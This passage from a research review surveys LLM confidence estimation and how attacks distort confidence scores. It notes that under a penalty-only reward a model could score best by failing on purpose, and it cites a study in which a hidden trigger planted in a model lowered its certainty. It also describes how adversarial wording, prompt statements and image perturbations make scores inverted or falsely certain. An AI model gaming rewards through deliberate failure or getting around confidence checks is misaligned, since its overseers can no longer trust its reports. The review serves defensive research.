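where φ stands for the activations, θ for the weights the probe learns and σ for a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is cross-entropy, as for P(IK). The probe's AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and 0.65 on mathematics. A full second model that read the same reasoning and answers reached 0.66 and 0.78.

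This is a weak result for a probe that can see the answer, but it comes from one model and one layer. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, the best layer was usually earlier than the last one. Damani and colleagues didn't train a probe on the question alone, so their results don't show how much the answer contributed.

### New models and new subjects

The general predictor transferred well to models whose answers it was not trained on. For Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, its AUROC was within 0.001 of that of a predictor trained on Qwen's own answers. The general predictor's ECE was below 0.03 for both models.

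Changing the questions caused more trouble. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its percentages were less accurate, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023. P(IK) showed the same pattern on arithmetic. The researchers then used 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked answers, to learn how often answers with each score were correct. This brought the ECE down to 0.031 without retraining the predictor.

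Rankings don't always transfer, though. Damani and colleagues' second model had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics but averaged only 0.55 on five other question sets. This may be because it was trained only on mathematics, whereas MMLU and trivia cover many subjects. P(IK) also transferred better to word problems after training on four tasks, and the best question-only probes were trained on trivia rather than on narrower sets such as birth years.

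### Training one model to give both

The rival approach keeps the answer and the confidence together and trains the model to get both right. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. In their method, called RLCR, Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for poor confidence:

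reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, so honest confidence gives the highest expected score for any given answer. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, given with 80% confidence, scores 0.64 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

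Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0, while the honest 80% answer would average −0.16, so a model could score best by failing on purpose. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one can also make a deliberate failure score higher than an honest guess.

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and another for accuracy alone. The jointly trained model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a percentage. For the model trained on accuracy, they also obtained confidence in three other ways. Each cell gives AUROC followed by ECE, and "new subjects" is the average over other question sets.

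| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | New subjects after HotpotQA | Mathematics | New subjects after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training, stated confidence | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Accuracy training, token probability | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.43 |
| Accuracy training, probe | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.30 |
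| Accuracy training, second model | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Joint training | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

Joint training hardly affected accuracy on the training subjects. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1% with joint training and 63.0% without it, and on mathematics it was 72.7% and 72.9%. Joint training gave better confidence estimates than the second model on HotpotQA and on new subjects. On mathematics, the second model separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but the two methods were equally calibrated.

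The joint model caught up in mathematics when it was first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC rose to 0.78 and its ECE fell to 0.08, but its accuracy on new subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Token probability had the highest AUROC of any method on HotpotQA, even though the researchers describe it as performing poorly. It was poorly calibrated there, but adjusting the scores using some answers marked right or wrong could correct much of that without retraining the model.

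Besides being trained differently, the joint model analysed its uncertainty in writing before it gave a number, while the second model gave a number at once. When the researchers told the joint model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on new subjects, both slightly worse than the second model's. The joint model's better calibration may therefore come from the written analysis rather than from joint training. A fairer test would let the second model write an analysis too.

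A separate classifier of this size requires training and running two large models. Joint training requires only one, but that model's replies on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens (113 without the analysis), compared with 92 for the model trained on accuracy.

Better discrimination isn't guaranteed either, since the same kind of reward improved calibration but not discrimination in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Damani and colleagues' starting model had an AUROC of only about 0.55, which left a lot of room for improvement.

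### Declining to answer

One use for a confidence score is to decide when a system should decline to answer. Suppose a service receives ten questions, and its model has a 90% chance of being right on each of six and a 40% chance on each of the other four. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores an average of p − 4 × (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.8.

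| Policy | Expected right | Expected wrong | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | 7.0 | 3.0 | −5 |
| Answer six at random | 4.2 | 1.8 | −3 |
| Decline all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only those above 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 | +3 |

A perfectly accurate score for the whole batch, like the ones AFCE produces, would be seven out of ten here. From it, the service would learn that about three answers will be wrong, but not which ones. It could use only the first three policies, the best of which is to decline everything, because the fourth requires a score for each question.

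The scores must also be calibrated near the cut-off. If they were 98% for the easier questions and 85% for the harder ones, they would rank the questions perfectly, but all ten would pass the cut-off of 80% and the service would lose 5 points.

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and other models of that time on questions from Google searches. GPT-3.5 described about 79% of its answers as certain, and about 47% of those were right. A cut-off on token probability, chosen using a fifth of the questions, accepted 36% of the answers, and about 64% of those were right. But the best cut-off varied considerably from one set of questions to another, so each new set would need its own answers marked right or wrong.

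Ni and colleagues chose the cut-off that classified the most answers correctly as right or wrong, which penalizes withholding a right answer as much as giving a wrong one. A service that loses four points for each mistake would need a stricter cut-off and would answer fewer questions.

A better ranking lets a system answer more questions at the same error rate. *Generalized Correctness Models* used different scores to decide which of Llama-3-70B's answers to give, allowing at most 5% of the given answers to be wrong. Coverage, the share of questions answered, was 30.0% higher with the general predictor than with Llama's own P(True), and 10.8% higher than with a predictor trained only on Llama's answers.

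## Whether separated confidence resists attack

If a service declines to answer when confidence is low, attackers have a reason to tamper with the confidence score. They can lower it to make the service withhold correct answers, or raise it to make the service give wrong ones. When a model writes its answer and its confidence in one reply, a misleading passage in the prompt can distort both. Computing confidence separately may protect the score, because the misleading passage need not be part of the input used to compute it. How well this works depends on what the attacker can alter and what the separate prompt, probe or model receives.

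### What separation can keep out

The table shows which changes would affect each kind of separated score. It applies when a separate prompt or a second model receives the question and, where relevant, the answer, but not the developer's standing instructions to the answering model.

| What the attacker alters | Prompt before the answer | Prompt after the answer | Probe | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
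| Question | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Standing instructions | no | through the answer | yes | through the answer |
| Answer | no | yes | only if read after the answer | yes |
| Activations during answering | no | through the answer | yes | through the answer |
| The second model itself | no | no | no | yes |

No way of separating confidence from the answer protects it against changes to the question, because every confidence score depends on the question. Against the other changes, asking the model for its confidence before it answers looks safest, since none of them affect that score.

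That isolation also has a drawback. Suppose a model normally gets eight of ten questions right, and AFCE estimates eight. An attacker then plants a misleading document in only the answering prompt, and the model gets three right. The estimate is still eight, so it doesn't reflect the five additional errors. A prompt after the answer or a second model could catch some of them, because it receives the answers but not the document. But the answers might repeat the document's false claims persuasively enough to mislead that check too.

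### Small changes to the question

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether an attacker who sees only a model's replies can lower its stated confidence. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 questions each from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning). They asked for confidence in four ways, all of which put the answer and the confidence in the same reply. One of the four averaged over several replies.

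The attacks made small changes to a question, such as synonyms or typing errors, while keeping its meaning roughly the same. Where an attack worked, confidence typically fell by about 20 points. The averages for two of the four attacks were:

| | Synonyms | Synonyms, swaps and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29% | 43% |
| Average fall on those questions | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
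| Average fall over all questions | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Right answers that changed | 22% | 42% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 35% | 74% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B lost between 4 and 7 points on average in a smaller test.

The study's much higher headline figures are a 30% reduction in average confidence and changes to 100% of right answers. The largest reduction, 29.5 points, came when Obadinma and Zhu added a reusable piece of text to Llama-3-8B's standing instructions and had it reason step by step on TruthfulQA. Across all question sets and formats, such text lowered Llama's confidence by an average of 10.3 points and GPT-3.5's by 1.6.

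Some of the 100% figures come from the same combination of model, format and questions. In the attacks on question wording, the published percentages for this combination fit only seven right answers out of 200, although Llama got 126 right when it answered without reasoning. The answers were probably recorded incorrectly, so these extreme results are a poor guide to the usual effect.

Common defences did little to stop the attacks. Two of them alter every prompt before it reaches the model, which changed the model's confidence even when there was no attack. On unattacked StrategyQA questions, rewording the prompt raised Llama's average confidence by 25 points. A filter for unnatural text let most of the successful attacks through in eight of nine tests.

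### Asking for confidence in a separate step

An appendix to the study tests separation directly. The model first answered the question. A second prompt then showed it the answer, without saying that the model had written it, and asked for a confidence score. Obadinma and Zhu concluded that this brought few benefits. The table shows the average fall in confidence across the four attacks on question wording, calculated from their published results.

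| | Same reply | Separate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 3.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MedMCQA | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MedMCQA | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 0.9 | 4.3 |

Confidence fell further with the separate prompt in four of the six cases, including all three for GPT-3.5. Llama's StrategyQA results are hard to interpret because its average confidence before any attack was 43% when given in the same reply as the answer and 94% with the separate prompt.

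The second prompt presumably included the altered question, since a model can hardly judge an answer without the question. If so, the test shows that separation doesn't help when the attacker can change the question, but it doesn't show whether separation helps when the altered text appears only in the answering prompt. Attacks on the standing instructions would be a better test, because a separate confidence prompt can leave those instructions out. In many cases, these attacks were also at least as effective as attacks on the question. When the model gave its confidence in the same reply as its answer, attacking the standing instructions with a combination of synonyms, swaps and deletions lowered confidence by 11.2 points on average.

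### Resistant or unresponsive

A confidence score can also resist attack because it hardly responds to anything. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions one at a time, the models changed their answers increasingly often, but their average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the words were gone.

Perturbations designed to cause errors rather than change confidence also had little effect on confidence. On altered film reviews, GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging whether they were positive fell from 100% to 86%, but its average confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. Its confidence was robust in that it barely changed, but it was therefore little help in detecting the new errors.

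GPT-3.5's confidence was much easier to lower when the model gave a separate score for each step of its reasoning. These scores started lower, at 63% to 85% on average, and the synonym attack reduced them by 7 to 14 points. In the ordinary format, confidence started at about 95% and the same attack reduced it by less than one point. AFCE also tends to lower confidence and make it more responsive to difficulty, so its scores could be easier to attack for the same reason. This is only an inference from a different method.

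A fall in confidence can improve calibration. In one case, an attack reduced Llama-3-70B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.300 to 0.187, because the original scores were too high. Whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones is therefore a better measure of an attack's harm than how far confidence falls.

### False certainty

Obadinma and Zhu optimised attacks only to lower confidence. They note that attacks could also raise it, but that scores have less room to rise because they are already high. The answers that matter most, however, are wrong ones that a model has rated low, and those scores still have room to rise.

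Raising confidence can also do more damage than lowering it. The service in the earlier example loses 4 points for each wrong answer and answers only when confidence is above 80%. With accurate confidence scores, it answers the six easier questions out of ten, for an expected total of 3 points. If an attacker lowers every score below the cut-off, it answers nothing and earns 0, which is 3 points worse. If the attacker instead raises the four low scores above the cut-off, it answers all ten and its expected total drops to −5, which is 8 points worse.

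Models do raise their scores when the prompt tells them to. In another appendix, Obadinma and Zhu added statements to the prompt that told the model plainly how confident to be. Where a statement in the question lowered confidence, the average fall was 21 points for Llama-3-8B and 27 for GPT-3.5. Where one raised confidence, the average rise was about 7 points for both models. The largest rise was in GPT-3.5's step-by-step scores, from an average of 69% to 97%. The same statements had less effect in the standing instructions, especially on GPT-3.5. A separate prompt that repeats the user's message would also include any such statement, unless it was removed first.

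Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well 19 methods of estimating confidence separate right answers from wrong ones when the prompt encourages false certainty. The methods included a probe and prompts that ask the model to check its answer, and the tests used trivia and mathematics questions with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Typing errors and earlier conversation in the prompt had little effect on most methods, but text that encouraged certainty weakened many of them. Methods based on agreement between several sampled answers held up best. The researchers suggest no reason for this, but one possibility is that encouragement changes how sure a model sounds more than which answers it gives.

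### Changing the score but not the answer

Obadinma and Zhu found that attacks can lower a model's confidence without changing its answer, so a service that watched only for changed answers would miss these attacks. When they rejected any alteration that changed the answer, confidence fell by an average of 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.0 for GPT-3.5, almost as much as when the answer was free to change (about 10.2 and 5.1).

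*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) had already shown a similar effect on multiple-choice questions, with an attacker who could tamper with the model. A hidden trigger in the question made the model much less certain without changing its answer.

The most thorough test concerns models that answer questions about images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions each, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value in the image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every character of the model's answer had to stay the same.

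The researchers attacked seven confidence scores, including token probability, probes, and scores that combine several others. Without an attack, the median AUROC of the seven was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. When the attacker knew which answers were right, and so could lower their scores and raise those of wrong answers, the median was 0.09 or less in every case. An AUROC near zero means that wrong answers almost always score higher than right ones. The attack reduced the AUROC to below 0.5, the chance level, in 83 of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set. In the other, the AUROC was 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance.

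A real attacker would rarely know which answers were right, so the researchers also tested an attacker who used the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. This attack had a smaller effect, but it still reduced AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two scores tested, leaving both worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

One of the seven scores, a probe version of P(IK), is taken before the model writes anything, so it is the closest to AFCE. It did not resist the attack. For the smallest model, InternVL3.5-2B, its AUROC fell to 0.02 and 0.03 on two of the question sets. The answer could not affect a score taken this early, but the altered image could, because it was part of the question.

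The attack also made it counterproductive to use a system that withholds low-scoring answers. The system's cut-off let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. The attack images were designed to distort token probability, but the system used a different score, which combined several signals from inside the model. Even so, in the worst case, 84.8% of the wrong answers went from rejected to accepted. At the model's normal error rate, accepting every answer would have given 89.5% accuracy. The system raised this to 96.1% on unaltered images, but under attack only 65.4% of the answers it accepted were right. Under attack, the system did worse than accepting everything in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and in all 12 when the attack targeted the system's own score.

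This is evidence against treating two different scores from the same model as independent. But the effect was not universal, since images designed to distort token probability caused far fewer wrong acceptances for Gemma 3 12B.

### Training a probe to resist

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained probes to ignore the changes that their attack caused. This made the probes more resistant but less informative. On one question set, Gemma's least protected probe had an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 under attack, while its most protected probe had 0.629 and 0.385. The probe that did best under attack, for LLaVA-OneVision, had an AUROC of 0.755 without an attack and 0.536 with one, just below the 0.55 minimum the researchers had set in advance for success.

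The probes resisted attack partly because they responded less to the input, as with GPT-3.5's nearly constant scores. The researchers trained only the probes, not the underlying models, so these results don't rule out a model whose activations are harder to manipulate.

### A second model, in and out of reach

An image designed to fool the answering model may not fool a second model, because the second has different internals. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the image, question and answer to another of the four models and used its judgment as the confidence score. The table shows this score's average AUROC over nine pairings of models, excluding three where a technical mismatch weakened the strongest attack.

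| Attacker's access to the second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.688 |
| None | 0.589 |
| Can see whether it accepts an answer | 0.620 |
| Can see its score | 0.496 |
| Full access | 0.223 |

Separation gave real but partial protection when the attacker had no access to the second model. The second model lost about half of its advantage over chance, while the answering model's own scores had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same altered images. Letting the attacker see whether the second model accepted each answer made no difference beyond the margin of error. An attacker who could see its exact score could reduce it to chance, and one with full access could reverse its ranking.

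These figures also come from an attacker who knows which answers are right, so they show the worst case. The study has no equivalent test of a second model against an attacker without that knowledge.

A service can therefore make a second model safer by keeping its scores private, but only while they stay private. A stronger second model may also help. The judgments that survived attacks based on the second model's visible decisions were mostly those where its original score was far from the cut-off, and a model that separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly makes more judgments of this kind.

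### Long answers and other limits

Some internal scores resisted the attack when answers were long. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a reasoning prompt to get answers of about 80 to 100 tokens from three models, while the fourth, Molmo2-4B, gave answers of about 25 tokens without one. Token probability fell below chance for all four. P(IK) also fell below chance for Gemma (from 0.67 to 0.38) and Molmo (from 0.68 to 0.43), but for InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, both P(IK) and a probe read after the answer stayed between 0.58 and 0.62. None of the properties the researchers examined, including size and answer length, explained this difference between models.

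The main attack requires control over the image and full access to the answering model, which anyone can get if the model's weights are public. The attacker must also design the attack for each image and each model. Altered images that reduced the original model's token-probability AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76 reduced another model's by at most 0.05. A single alteration applied to every image had barely more effect than random noise. Strong image compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move P(IK) by about a quarter to three fifths, but it also changed 3% to 36% of the model's answers.

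The results may not carry over to text. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, while a change of wording replaces whole tokens and is easier to notice. Obadinma and Zhu's text attacks caused much smaller drops, although their attacker saw only the replies and they measured average confidence rather than discrimination. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left verbal confidence out of their main results and did not attack methods that compare several answers, the kind that held up best in Bakman and colleagues' tests.

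### What this means for AFCE

Neither attack study tested AFCE, and Xu and colleagues report no attacks on it either. The P(IK) results suggest that estimating confidence before answering offers no protection if the attacker controls the question. In Xu and colleagues' role-play experiments, a description of an expert was enough to raise a confidence estimate made without answering.

AFCE may have another weakness because it puts ten questions in one prompt. If ten users each supply one question, a statement about confidence in one question could change the estimate for all ten. Asking about each question separately would prevent this, but that is not the method Xu and colleagues tested.

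AFCE should be safest when the misleading text is only in the answering prompt, for example in a retrieved document or altered standing instructions. The attack then leaves the confidence prompt unchanged, so it cannot change the score. If the text also makes the answers worse, the service needs a second check that examines the answers themselves.
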